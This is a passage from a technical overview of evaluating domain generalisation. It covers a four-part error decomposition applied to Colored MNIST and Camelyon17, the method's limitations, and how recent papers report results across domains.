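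Galstyan and colleagues applied this to two datasets. One is a variant of Colored MNIST with new random digit colours in each domain. With most methods, the training domains could not be told apart by their features, but an unseen domain was still easy to distinguish from them. The features still separated the digits within each domain, so nearly all the error came from the third and fourth parts. One method penalises information about the domain in the features. With a low penalty, its total error stayed above 70% throughout training but gradually shifted from underfitting to the other three kinds, which an accuracy score would not have shown. With a stronger penalty, its test error was 9%, the same as on the training domains.

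On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from five hospitals, inseparability was the largest part of the error for the models that did well. As training made the hospitals harder to tell apart in the features, the features often became worse at separating tumours from healthy tissue at a new hospital. Galstyan and colleagues then froze the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only the classifier. The error at the test hospital was 7.7% with ERM, or 7.0% without weight decay, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from random weights. They see this as a reason to work on the classifier on top of rich features. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so freezing the features may explain only part of the improvement.

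The method needs labels from the test domain, so it can diagnose a finished model but not help to choose one under the rules of domain generalisation. Its "best" classifiers are only estimates from logistic regression. At Camelyon17's validation hospital, the estimated lower limit on the error was 12.3%, but a trained classifier had an error of 9.7%. The analysis also assumes that class proportions are the same in every domain, which rules out Terra Incognita and VLCS unless they are rebalanced. Mislabelled images would add to inseparability, just as poor features do.

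### What recent papers report

Papers still usually report the plain mean over domains as their main result, as *CrossFlowDG* and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* do. Dong and colleagues give their main results without error bars.

Some papers report more than this. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* adds worst-domain accuracy to its ablation study. Liu et al. and Zaveri give intervals for the average gain and also count losses, by run or by test domain. Rank tests and the four-part decomposition seem to be much rarer, although the decomposition's code is public and the ranks can be computed from the accuracies that papers already print.
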